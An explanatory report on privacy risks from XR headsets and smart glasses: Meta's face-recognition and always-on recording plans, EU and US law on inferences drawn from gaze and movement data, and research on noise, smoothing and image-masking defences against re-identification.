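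Meta replied that the findings showed only that it was exploring such features, and that "nothing has shipped to consumers and no final decision has been made". Meta had put the models on customers' phones, but customers could not use them, so its statement is accurate if "shipped" means a working feature and wrong if it means the software. The 50 million downloads overstate the number of people who could have used NameTag, since Meta reported selling about 7 million pairs of glasses in 2025.

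Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June, a day after the report, and denied that the timing was related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). According to EFF, Meta declined to tell WIRED whether NameTag would return or what had happened to any data from internal testing. It appears not to have announced a return since then. EFF expects Meta to keep pursuing face recognition. Meta has also filed a patent for glasses that recognise the people at an event and assemble a highlight reel of what they did, but this is weak evidence of a plan because companies patent many things they never sell.

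Meta also said it was "not building a central face database". Keeping faceprints on the wearer's phone would stop Meta, or a hacker who broke into its servers, from searching all of them at once. It would do less to protect the people in front of the camera. Constantin writes that the code also stored unrecognised faces on the phone. An app that does this can recognise a stranger at a second meeting without knowing their name, and the stranger has no say in it. The code that researchers found compared faces only with those on the phone, whereas the two students' I-XRAY system searched the web for matches. The broader version in the memo would presumably have needed a larger collection of faces.

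### Glasses that record all day

Meta's current glasses take a picture only when the wearer presses a button or speaks to the assistant, apart from false activations and Live AI sessions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Meta is also testing prototypes with a "super sensing" mode, which collects audio all the time and takes a photo every few seconds so that the wearer can later ask an AI about anything they saw or heard. The Decoder's *Meta tests always-on AI glasses that capture your entire day* attributes these details to several people familiar with the project. Daring Fireball's *Meta Reportedly Has a Slew of New Smart Glasses Planned* (2026) relays a separate report from *The Information* that Meta planned to test a "supersensing" prototype in the autumn.

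Glasses that take a photo every five seconds would take 720 an hour and 8,640 in a 12-hour day. Executives have discussed leaving the recording light off in this mode, although the plans could change. Meta said that it does not comment on internal prototypes and that it builds privacy into its products from the start.

Under the reported design, Meta would not store the raw photos and audio, and the wearer could not retrieve them either. That would prevent a repeat of the Sama case if it meant that no person ever saw the pictures. But glasses that can tell people where they left their keys must keep some record, perhaps a written description or a list of objects and places. Such a record is smaller than the video, much easier to search and more useful for profiling. It could show whom the wearer met, what medicine was on the table and how often they visited a bar.

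### AI conversations and advertising

Meta provides the clearest documented example of a company drawing conclusions about people from their AI conversations. In October 2025, it announced that from 16 December it would use people's voice and text conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they saw. Meta gave the example of someone who talks to the assistant about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. Press reports at the time said the change also covered recordings and pictures that people analysed with the AI on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

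An interest in hiking is a harmless inference that most people would expect. Meta said it would not choose advertisements based on conversations about sensitive topics, including health, religion, sexual orientation and political views, so the earlier request to buy insulin should not lead to advertisements for diabetes products. To exclude that request, however, Meta's software first has to classify it as being about health, so the rule limits how the company uses such inferences without preventing them. Indirect clues are harder to filter. Someone who repeatedly asks for low-sugar recipes has not mentioned an illness, and the software might classify the requests as cooking.

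The ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable with a chatbot's provider using inferences than with advertisers using them. Meta both provides the assistant and sells the advertising, so a wearer can't use that distinction to accept one use and refuse the other. An advertiser can benefit from a conversation without receiving it, because Meta itself can choose who sees the ad.

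### Headsets, and what a lack of cases can show

These cases concern glasses or the assistant on them, and most are about people seeing or storing recordings. Neither these cases nor the four app audits document a headset app or platform that inferred a wearer's health, age or personality from gaze, movement or a room map. The closest evidence comes from Trimananda and colleagues, who found a link to advertising in policies disclosing movement and play-area data.

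The difference may be partly due to how each kind of exposure comes to light. An annotator who sees a stranger in a bathroom understands at once what has gone wrong and can tell a reporter, and a bystander can notice a camera. But an estimate that a player is anxious might be a number in a database that no employee ever reads, and the player would see only an advertisement. The public would probably learn of such a practice only through a whistleblower, a court case, a regulator's inspection or the company's own announcement.

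How much a lack of known cases should reassure anyone therefore depends on how likely a real case would be to surface. Suppose someone starts with a probability p that at least one headset company or app makes sensitive inferences of this kind, and that such a practice would have a probability d of becoming public. If no case has come to light, the probability becomes:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

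With p = 0.3 and d = 0.9, the estimate falls from 30% to about 4%. With d = 0.05, it falls only to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but inferences drawn on a company's own servers are probably closer to the second case, where silence barely changes the estimate. This reasoning does not support an accusation either, because the starting estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as a company's incentives and the data it can reach.

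The data a company can access differs between platforms. Apple says it does not receive eye input from the Vision Pro, but that assurance does not cover everything a wearer says to an assistant. Google's permission rules for gaze on Android XR do not specify what Google does with pictures and speech sent to its own assistant.

Samsung is due to start selling its glasses in December 2026. It has promised not to train AI on audio, video or screen-sharing data from them, but this may not cover still images. That matters because some pictures from Meta's glasses reached reviewers after wearers asked about something in view. Samsung's promise also doesn't rule out human review for other reasons, such as checking the quality of answers. If wearers use Google's Gemini on the glasses, as they can on the Galaxy XR, both Google's and Samsung's terms would apply to those requests.

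## How does the law treat what a model infers about a person?

If a VR game guesses from gaze data that a player has a medical condition, its developer holds an inference the player never supplied as well as the data itself. European Union law protects inferences about health, sexuality or belief about as strongly as facts the person disclosed. In the United States, protection depends on the state where the wearer lives, the size of the company and the type of data behind the inference. No court appears to have ruled on inferences from gaze or movement in a headset, so applying these laws to XR means reasoning from other cases.

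### Inferred health, sexuality and beliefs under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whoever produced it. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a model's score for a player is the player's personal data.

Article 9 gives stronger protection to "special-category" data. This includes data revealing ethnic origin, religion, politics or union membership, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. A company can use such data only under a few exceptions, and for a game or smart glasses the realistic one is usually explicit consent. With ordinary personal data, a company can often rely on its own "legitimate interests" and let people object afterwards.

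The leading case on inference, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), came from Lithuania, where heads of bodies that received public money had to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but the couple's names together can reveal the person's sexual orientation. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether facts that emerge only through "comparison or deduction" get the stronger protection given to sensitive data.

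Article 9 of the GDPR restricts data "revealing" someone's politics or religion but data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link between the data and the trait. The court rejected that distinction, partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's state of health. It also reasoned that leaving out indirect disclosures would defeat the purpose of the stronger protection.

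In a later case, decided in 2023, about the websites and apps that Meta's users visited, the court held that data can be sensitive even if the company did not mean to collect sensitive data and the conclusion drawn from the data is wrong, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*. If a classifier flags 1,160 players as having a neurological condition and is wrong about 980 of them, as in the earlier calculation, all 1,160 results would be health data.

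The other case concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), an order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data even without a prescription, and even if the customer may be buying it for someone else. The seller must explain clearly what it does with the data and get explicit consent. The court also allowed national laws that let competitors sue over GDPR violations.

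If someone in the EU says "remind me to buy insulin" to a headset, the transcript is probably health data, whether the insulin is for the wearer or a relative, because the request is very similar to an order for medicine.

It is much less clear whether gaze or motion data is sensitive before anyone analyses it. Researchers can train models to estimate health from many kinds of data, so reading the law broadly would make nearly all headset data special-category data. Even a game that uses motion data only to move an avatar's hands would then need explicit consent. After the Lithuanian ruling, *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked where the reasoning would naturally stop.

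In the cases so far, an ordinary person could make the inference from a partner's name or the label on a medicine. Inferring an illness from eye movements takes a trained model, which the developer may never run. A court could reasonably treat that inference as too remote. But the courts in those cases stressed broad protection, so a developer cannot count on that outcome.

The biometric category is narrower because it depends on purpose. It excludes gaze data used only for foveated rendering but includes gaze signatures used to unlock a headset, like those Lohr and colleagues built. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the rest of the GDPR still applies to eye and body data outside the special categories.

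### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited special-category data to data that directly reveals a sensitive characteristic, which would have excluded inferences. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the Commission removed this limit from the published version. Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" by the removal (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

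The published proposal still contains new exceptions, including one that would let sensitive data remain in an AI system if removing it took disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, argues that this would weaken protection for both disclosed and inferred sensitive data, particularly in large systems that outsiders cannot examine.

EU member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. They would keep the current definition of personal data but let companies train AI on such data under "legitimate interests", with a right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). They would also add safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Final negotiations can start only after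 the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Until they finish, the existing GDPR applies.

### What the AI Act bans and regulates

The EU's AI Act directly regulates some inferences, including emotion recognition, which it defines as using AI to identify or infer someone's emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, includes data that cannot identify the person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), which do not bind courts, list eye tracking, voice and gait among the behavioural characteristics that can supply such data.

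The guidelines count software as recognising emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only notes a smile. Judging mood from written text is outside the definition because words are not biometric data. The definition therefore covers a voice assistant that infers annoyance from a wearer's tone, but not one that infers it from the transcript.

The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Other uses are legal but classed as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Commission gives the example of voice assistants that infer customers' emotions to choose advertisements. The ban does not cover them, although separate rules on manipulation might.

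The same model can therefore be legal or illegal depending on who uses it. Danry and colleagues' reading assistant used gaze to find passages a reader did not understand. A school that used such a system to infer pupils' interest and attention would break the ban. So would an employer who used it to detect boredom, unless a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, as when operating heavy machinery. A bank that used it on customers reading a loan agreement would not break this ban. A school may track pupils' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, provided the software does not infer emotions.

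The Act also bans some biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. No one may use it to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not list health, age or gender. An annex to the Act classes categorisation by other sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk.

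The table applies both laws to conclusions that a company might draw from gaze, face or movement data.

| Conclusion about the wearer | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation or religion | Special-category data | Banned everywhere |
| A medical condition | Special-category data | Not banned, probably high-risk |
| Anger or boredom | Usually ordinary personal data | Banned at work and in education, high-risk elsewhere |
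| Age or gender | Ordinary personal data | Not banned, may be high-risk |
| Tiredness | Ordinary data, unless it indicates illness | Not emotion recognition |

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Act's bans have applied since February 2025.

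The amendment did not delay the duty to tell people when an emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation system is analysing them, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. This duty is the closest rule in force to a requirement that companies disclose inference itself, but they have to tell people only that the system is operating, not what it inferred about them.

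The Act also bans building face-recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet. The Commission considers searching the web for matches to one person's picture to be targeted, and so outside the ban. I-XRAY, the students' system for identifying strangers, did roughly this. A company selling such a service would still need a GDPR exception to process the faceprints, and it could hardly get explicit consent from every passer-by.

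### Inferences under US law

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading privacy policies. The states have written most of the specific rules.

California's Consumer Privacy Act comes closest to the European approach. It defines personal information as anything that could reasonably be linked to a consumer or household. Jarin and colleagues note that inferences are one of the definition's 12 categories. The statute covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally. A business does not have to reveal trade secrets, so a player could learn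 what a model inferred but perhaps not how.

California mostly gives people rights they can use after a business has their data, while the EU requires permission first. An adult in California can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as health data, to certain purposes. That right applies only if the business uses the information to infer characteristics, so it could cover gaze data in one app but not the same data in another. The right to deletion covers information collected "from the consumer", which, read literally, leaves out conclusions the business reached itself. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or number of consumers, so many small VR studios are exempt.

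Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is stricter but covers less. A company needs written consent before it collects a voiceprint, a fingerprint, a retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and people can sue for $1,000 or more. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this list does not explicitly include eye tracking or behaviour. The list also omits head and hand movements, although they can identify people.

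Face and hand tracking are harder to classify because both measure the shape of the body. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that the law did not cover numerical descriptions of faces that could not identify anyone. Under that approach, software that only copies a raised eyebrow onto an avatar is probably exempt, while the faceprints in Meta's unreleased NameTag code would probably be covered if the company used them. The law does not regulate inferences themselves, so it would be difficult to use against a model that guesses age or mood from a voice without creating a voiceprint.

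State health-data laws address inference more directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that an algorithm infers from non-health data. A company needs consent to collect this information, unless it is necessary for a service the customer requested, and signed authorisation to sell it. People can sue under the act, which applies to companies of any size. Colorado's privacy regulations define "sensitive data inferences", including those about health, and require consent for them. Companies do not need consent for people over 13 if the purpose is obvious and they delete the inference within 24 hours without sharing it.

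California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but the definitions may not cover gaze data. California's definition covers measurements of nervous-system activity and excludes information inferred from "nonneural" data. Nerves control the eyes, so a lawyer could argue that eye tracking measures the nervous system indirectly. But the camera records eye position, and inferring something about the brain from that looks much like the inference California excludes. Colorado's definition applies only to data used for identification.

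The federal rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before an online service for children under 13 collects their personal information. An amended version, with a compliance deadline of April 2026, expanded the definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone, such as voiceprints, gait patterns and facial templates. The definition does not mention gaze, but information about a child counts as personal once a company combines it with an identifier such as a username. The statute concerns information collected from a child, so it less clearly covers conclusions a company draws later.

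Wiretap laws restrict the capture of speech but mostly don't cover what a company infers from a conversation it recorded lawfully. Federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, while California requires everyone's agreement to record a confidential conversation. The owner in *Subia* relies on California's law, which targets intentional recording, so his claim may fail if a wake-word error caused the recordings. Wiretap law might apply if an app recovered spoken words from a headset's motion sensors, as Shi and colleagues did in their experiment, even if the app never used the microphone.

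### A game that estimates attention problems

Suppose a studio sells a VR game that requests eye tracking. As the player searches a scene for hidden objects, a model uses how often their gaze wanders to score the likelihood that they have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The studio stores the score under the player's account and sells it to an advertising company. In its privacy policy, the studio discloses only that it collects "eye tracking data".

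In the EU, the ADHD score is health data, even if it is usually wrong. The studio needs explicit consent to produce the score and must separately and clearly explain that it sells it. A headset prompt asking to allow eye tracking meets neither requirement, because a player who lets a game track their eyes has not agreed to be tested for ADHD. A regulator could fine the studio up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

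The AI Act is harder to apply because its rules depend on what the score describes. The Commission treats inferring students' interest and attention as emotion recognition, and *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a system that monitors pupils' attention as prohibited. But the Commission says identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. A studio that called its output an "engagement score" would therefore probably have to tell players about the system now and meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. If it called the output an ADHD score, it could argue that it was inferring a medical condition. The system might then count as biometric categorisation by disability, which carries similar duties. If a school required pupils to play the game and the score measured attention, the ban would probably apply.

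In the United States, the answer changes with the player's address:

| Law | Does it cover the score? | What the studio would have to do | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy law | Yes, if the studio is big enough | Disclose that it makes and sells inferences, show players their scores on request, and let them opt out of sale | Whether players can have the score deleted |
| Illinois biometric law | Probably not | Nothing | Whether eye tracking could count as an iris or retina scan |
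| Washington health-data law | Yes | Get consent, and signed authorisation before selling | Whether a general "attention" score is about health |
| Colorado privacy law | Yes, if the studio is big enough | Get consent | Same as Washington |
| Neural-data laws | Probably not | Nothing | Whether eye movements measure nervous-system activity |
| Children's rule | If the game is for children under 13, or the studio knows a player is one | Get a parent's consent before collecting gaze data with an account name | Whether the score itself counts as collected from the child |
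| Wiretap law | No | Nothing | Little, as the game records no conversation |

The FTC could also argue that the policy misleads players by leaving out the test and the sale, even if the studio never denied doing either. The commission would have to show that the omission was likely to mislead reasonable players about something that mattered to them. The sale of an estimate of a medical condition would probably matter to them.

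An adult player in a state without such laws might have no other protection. The studio could also avoid many of the duties by never storing or selling the score. In Colorado, it might not need consent if it used the score only to make the next level easier, players would find that use obvious, and it deleted the score within a day. In the EU, it would still need explicit consent because the GDPR has no exception for brief use.

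### Consent or prohibition

The disagreement is about whether properly informed people can protect themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends letting wearers control which eye and face data companies collect and who receives it. It also recommends limiting the purposes for which companies use the data and requiring fresh notice or consent before a new use. This approach keeps useful applications available. A reader with dyslexia might want glasses that detect which words cause trouble, and a blanket ban on inferring difficulty from gaze would block them. The Forum also concedes that giving bystanders adequate notice may be impossible, which makes their informed consent hard to get.

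Lawmakers have banned some uses regardless of consent. The EU banned emotion recognition at work and in education because employees and pupils have little power to refuse, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiles that use special-category data, with no exceptions, according to Baker McKenzie. Illinois law relies mainly on consent, but it does not allow companies to sell biometric identifiers at all. In a 2021 joint opinion, European data protection authorities called for a broader ban on using AI to infer emotions in general, with narrow exceptions such as some medical uses.

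Some legal scholars would regulate the inference or its use instead of the type of data. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. Before drawing a high-risk conclusion, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant, and whether the method is reliable. The ADHD score would probably fail that test in a game sold for entertainment. Daniel Solove, a US law professor, argued in 2024 that special categories of data cannot work because algorithms can infer sensitive facts from almost any data, and that the law should focus on use, harm and risk. The uncertainty about unanalysed gaze data under the GDPR supports his objection.

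The evidence on wearers and developers favours rules that go beyond consent, since privacy policies contain little about inference and some developers do not realise how revealing their own data is. Better notices could fix part of this. Explicit consent is a reasonable rule when a wearer asks for a feature and knows who will receive the result. It works badly when a company sells the result to an insurer, because the wearer cannot foresee every buyer or check what each one does with it. Consent also could not have helped Riley's sister in the invented case from Zhan and colleagues, because the movements were not hers. Only a limit on what insurers may do with such inferences would have protected her.

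## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

Technical protections limit what a company can find out, whereas laws and privacy notices depend on companies following them. In their 2026 review of XR motion data, Ibragimov and colleagues sort the 50 papers on defences by where the protection acts between the wearer's body and a company's servers. Physical protections act before a sensor records anything, for example by covering the eye cameras. Stream protections change the data on the headset before apps or other users receive it. Aggregate protections change stored recordings before anyone releases them. They count 27 papers on streams, 20 on stored recordings and just three on physical protection, the only kind that works against the company that makes the headset.

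Of the 50 papers, 42 aim to prevent the wearer from being recognised, eight to protect information about behaviour and preferences, six health, six demographics and one mental states. The research therefore provides much more evidence about preventing re-identification than about preventing attribute inference, and a method that does one may not do the other.

### Withholding data

A platform can prevent apps from misusing raw gaze data by withholding it. It can run its eye-tracking model on the headset, delete the eye images and send an app only the wearer's button selection, as Apple does on the Vision Pro. Over ten minutes, a continuous gaze stream at 72 readings a second gives an app 43,200 positions, while a wearer who presses a button every ten seconds produces 60 events. Those events omit glances at items the wearer did not choose and the fast eye movements that help identify people.

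Event-only access may still let an app infer gaze from frame timing or an avatar's eyes. It also doesn't restrict the platform, which still has the full data.

The main drawback is that some useful apps need more than selections. The reading assistant that Danry and colleagues built relied on a record of everything the reader looked at. A platform could run such an assistant's model itself and send the app only the result, for instance that the reader did not understand a certain contract clause. That message contains far less data than a gaze stream, but it is an inference about the reader and probably more sensitive than the coordinates behind it. Platforms therefore have to consider what each message reveals as well as how much data it contains.

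*Meta-Guardian* (Sood, Selvaraj and Qu, 2025) describes a software kit for Quest Pro apps that uses a small model to decide whether gaze and facial-expression data is biometric, then blocks it or asks the wearer before anything leaves the headset. This would help developers who worry about sending too much data, but it offers little protection against dishonest ones, who can leave the kit out. A platform could avoid this weakness by running the check in the operating system.

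Keeping eye images on the headset matters because they are hard to disguise. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (2025) compares ways to hide the iris while keeping the image usable for gaze estimation. Blurring the images or adding noise kept them useful but did not stop deep-learning software from recognising people. Iris style transfer, which changes how the iris looks, made recognition much harder, but its basic version needs a lot of computation, which is a problem on a battery-powered headset.

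### Adding noise

If an app needs continuous data, the platform can make the data less exact. Differential privacy is the best-known way to decide how much noise to add. It requires that anyone who sees the output should find it almost equally likely whichever value a single record had. Formally, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs:

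Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee. With ε = 1, changing the record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, so the guarantee is very weak.

A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve. Its scale is the largest possible change in the true value divided by ε. Suppose a headset reports the horizontal position of the gaze within a field 40 degrees wide, treats each reading as a separate record, and uses ε = 10:

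scale = 40 / 10 = 4 degrees

standard deviation = √2 × 4 ≈ 5.7 degrees

At a distance of two metres, 5.7 degrees spans about 20 centimetres. An app could tell which wall poster the wearer was looking at, but it would often mistake one menu button for another.

This protection is easy to undo. A headset that takes 90 readings a second records about 24 readings of nearly the same position during a fixation of 0.27 seconds. If each reading has its own random error, the errors mostly cancel out when an app averages them:

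5.7 / √24 ≈ 1.2 degrees

The app can now estimate the position to within about 4 centimetres at two metres. The formal privacy guarantee is also negligible, because 24 readings at ε = 10 add up to a total ε of 240, which gives a limit of e²⁴⁰.

The platform could split a total of ε = 10 across the 24 readings. Each would then get noise with a scale of 96 degrees, more than twice the width of the field, and even their average would typically be off by about 28 degrees. The platform would do better to treat the fixation as one record, draw the noise once and report the same shifted position until the eyes move on. The error would then stay at about 5.7 degrees no matter how many readings the app averaged. But a wearer makes roughly 200 fixations a minute, and an app can combine those too. Bozkir and colleagues say this is a particular problem for eye tracking, because longer recordings need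 more noise, which may destroy the patterns that made the data useful.

Differential privacy works much better for statistics about many people. If a studio counts how many of 10,000 players noticed a new door in its game, changing one player's data changes the total by at most one. With ε = 1, the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 players, so the count loses almost no accuracy.

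Researchers have also applied differential privacy to gaze data. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, presented what they called the first gaze interface to use it, which adds noise to summary features of eye movements. They tested it with data from 20 people. According to Maynard and colleagues, the method can protect against re-identification and gender inference while leaving the data useful. A later system, Kaleido, adds noise to live gaze coordinates, but this takes about 8 milliseconds, most of the time a headset has to draw each frame. Kaleido also does not hide gaze from an app that measures frame timing.

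### What happened when people played with noisy gaze

*Privacy-Preserving Gaze Data Streaming in Immersive Interactive Virtual Reality* (Wilson, Ibragimov and colleagues, 2024) tested how well adding noise to gaze data protects people and how it feels to use. First, 26 people wore a Quest Pro and assembled sandwiches in a virtual shop for four 90-second rounds while the headset recorded their gaze. Recognition software matched a person's gaze in one round to their gaze in another 67.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for guessing.

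The researchers then altered the gaze data in four ways: adding random noise to every reading, rounding the readings to a coarse grid, keeping fewer readings per second, or smoothing the data by replacing each reading with a weighted average of recent ones. Keeping fewer readings barely helped. The table shows how often the software still identified people after each of the other changes, depending on what the attacker did.

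| Protection | No countermeasure | Attacker runs a standard noise filter | Attacker learns from data with and without the protection | Attacker knows the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 14.1% | 63.1% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| Rounding | 21.8% | 21.8% | 61.5% | 58.3% |
| Smoothing | 14.1% | 14.1% | 69.5% | 55.1% |

All three methods protect less well than the first column suggests. An ordinary filter that needed no knowledge of the method removed nearly all the benefit of random noise, for the same reason that averaging did in the example above. Smoothing and rounding still worked against the filter but failed against better-informed attackers. An attacker could learn about the method by recording volunteers on one headset that protects gaze and another that does not. An attacker who knew the exact method applied it to the recordings of known people before comparing them.

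In the second experiment, 18 people played an eye-controlled shooting game. They destroyed a target either by looking at it for half a second or by looking at it and pinching. Random noise was the worst for players, who found the game less usable and hit targets later. Strong rounding also made the game significantly less usable. Smoothing had no significant effect on usability, but only eight people tried it, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. All the methods caused fewer problems when players confirmed with a pinch.

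Smoothing makes the reported gaze lag behind the eyes. In a later test of the same method, the average covered the previous 1.2 seconds and gave more weight to recent readings, which produced an average lag of about 0.4 seconds. That delay is tolerable for choosing a menu item but far too long for foveated rendering, so a platform would have to draw the display with the original data and give apps only the smoothed version. Wilson and colleagues expect that competitive players would reject any protection that made them play worse.

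Smoothing also does little to hide interests. Someone who looks at an advertisement for five seconds will still appear to have looked at it for most of that time. The study tested only whether software could recognise people, and its 90-second sessions were short. The software identified people 26.9% of the time from five seconds of unprotected gaze, so an hour of play might give an attacker much more data for identifying them.

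Other researchers have therefore tried adding noise only to the inputs that matter most. *PrivateXR* (Kundu, Ahmed and Hoque, 2025) starts with models that estimate a wearer's motion sickness, emotion or activity. It ranks their inputs using SHAP, which measures how much each input contributes to a model's prediction, and adds differentially private noise only to the top quarter. For the motion-sickness model, this reduced the success of re-identification by up to 39%, while the model was still up to 97% accurate. It also ran up to twice as fast as adding noise to every input. The researchers put the system on an HTC Vive Pro with a menu of low, medium and high privacy settings, and 80% of participants in a user study reported high enjoyment at all settings.

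These are the best results from several models and tasks, so typical results will be lower. The inputs that matter most for predicting motion sickness may not be the ones that identify a person. Adding noise to a quarter of the inputs gives no formal privacy guarantee for the rest, and an attacker who knew the method could focus on those.

Ibragimov and colleagues found that 26 of the 50 defence papers tested only attackers who did not know about the protection, and just five reported results for both informed and uninformed attackers. Wearers would notice physical and stream protections while using the headset, but only ten of the 30 papers on them included a user study.

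### Protecting gaze and movement together

An app that receives noisy gaze data usually also receives the exact head position. Aziz and Komogortsev (2024), in *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, tested whether an attacker could use one type of data to get around the protection on the other. They used recordings of 38 people exploring indoor and outdoor VR scenes in two sessions.

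They protected gaze with the smoothing method of Wilson and colleagues. For the head and hands, they used part of MetaGuard, a tool by Nair and colleagues that adds differentially private noise to hide a person's height and arm span. They then trained recognition software separately on each combination of protected and unprotected data, so the attack was adapted to the protections.

| Data the attacker receives | Correct identifications |
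|---|---|
| Gaze, unprotected | 62.5% |
| Gaze, protected | 10.0% |
| Head, unprotected | 60.0% |
| Head, protected | 38.9% |
| Hands, unprotected | 42.5% |
| Hands, protected | 54.4% |
| Protected gaze and unprotected head | 70.0% |
| Protected gaze, unprotected head and hands | 72.5% |
| Gaze, head and hands, all unprotected | 75.0% |
| Gaze, head and hands, all protected | 40.8% |

Smoothing worked very well when the attacker had only gaze data. Aziz and Komogortsev give the chance of a correct random guess as 2.6%, or one in 38. However, they tested the software on only a quarter of the participants at a time, nine or ten people, so a guess would be right about 10% of the time. Compared with that 10%, protected gaze revealed nothing about identity. When the attacker also had the unprotected head position, the identification rate rose to 70%, about the same as with no protection.

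With all the data protected, the attacker still scored 40.8%. MetaGuard hides body size but not style of movement, which supplied most of the identifying information in the *Beat Saber* experiment. It had no clear effect on hand data. The attacker's score there rose from 42.5% to 54.4%, but this is probably chance, because results varied widely between the small test groups. Small differences elsewhere in the table mean little for the same reason.

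Smoothing defeated this attacker, yet an informed attacker in the study by Wilson and colleagues overcame it more than half the time. The difference may come from the training data. Wilson and colleagues used software trained on a much larger collection of gaze recordings, whereas Aziz and Komogortsev trained theirs on recordings from fewer than 30 people. A company with many users would be closer to the situation in the Wilson study.

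Hiding movement is harder than hiding gaze because an app needs the true position of the head to draw the scene correctly. Aziz and Komogortsev recommend combining several protections, including restricting which apps can read each data stream and giving apps simplified data when they do not need every reading.

### Pictures from glasses

Some research systems edit the picture from outward-facing cameras before an app receives it. *VisGuardian* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a system for augmented-reality glasses, detects sensitive objects such as documents, screens and people, and covers them by default. The wearer can click on one object to reveal or hide a whole group, such as everything of the same type or everything nearby. In a simulated home, 24 people set their preferences faster with this system than with a privacy slider or by choosing objects one at a time, and they preferred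 it.

The system takes 14 milliseconds to process a picture on the device and uses 1.7% more battery an hour. Its detector reached a mean average precision of 0.67 out of 1, a measure of how well it finds objects without false alarms, where a detection counts as correct if its outline overlaps the true one by at least half. The three other detectors tested scored 0.41 to 0.57, but this one still makes many mistakes, and any object it misses stays visible. The test pictures came from general photo collections, not from glasses. Covering objects also leaves the rest of the room visible, along with the wearer's hands and any clues to the location.

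People disagree about what is private. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *EgoVeil*, gave ten people Ray-Ban Meta glasses to record their daily lives, then asked them to mark what they would want to hide and explain why. Some wanted to hide the address labels on parcels, while others were happy to share them. *EgoVeil* then presents a system in which one model describes each part of a picture and another decides whether to keep it, mask it or ask the wearer. The second model looks up the wearer's earlier decisions, so it adapts without retraining.

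The researchers tested the system on each person after training it on the other nine. It caught 84.4% of the regions the wearer wanted to mask. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on each kind of decision, was 91.9%. If a video contained ten private details and the errors were independent, the system would hide all ten about 18% of the time (0.844¹⁰).

The system also depends heavily on a record of the wearer's preferences. In a separate comparison, balanced accuracy was 56.6% without any record and 95.8% with the full one. A new owner would therefore get the least protection and would have to answer questions to improve it. The stored answers are sensitive too, because they list what the owner most wants to hide. Both models run locally, but they were tested on recorded clips, and current glasses would struggle to run them.

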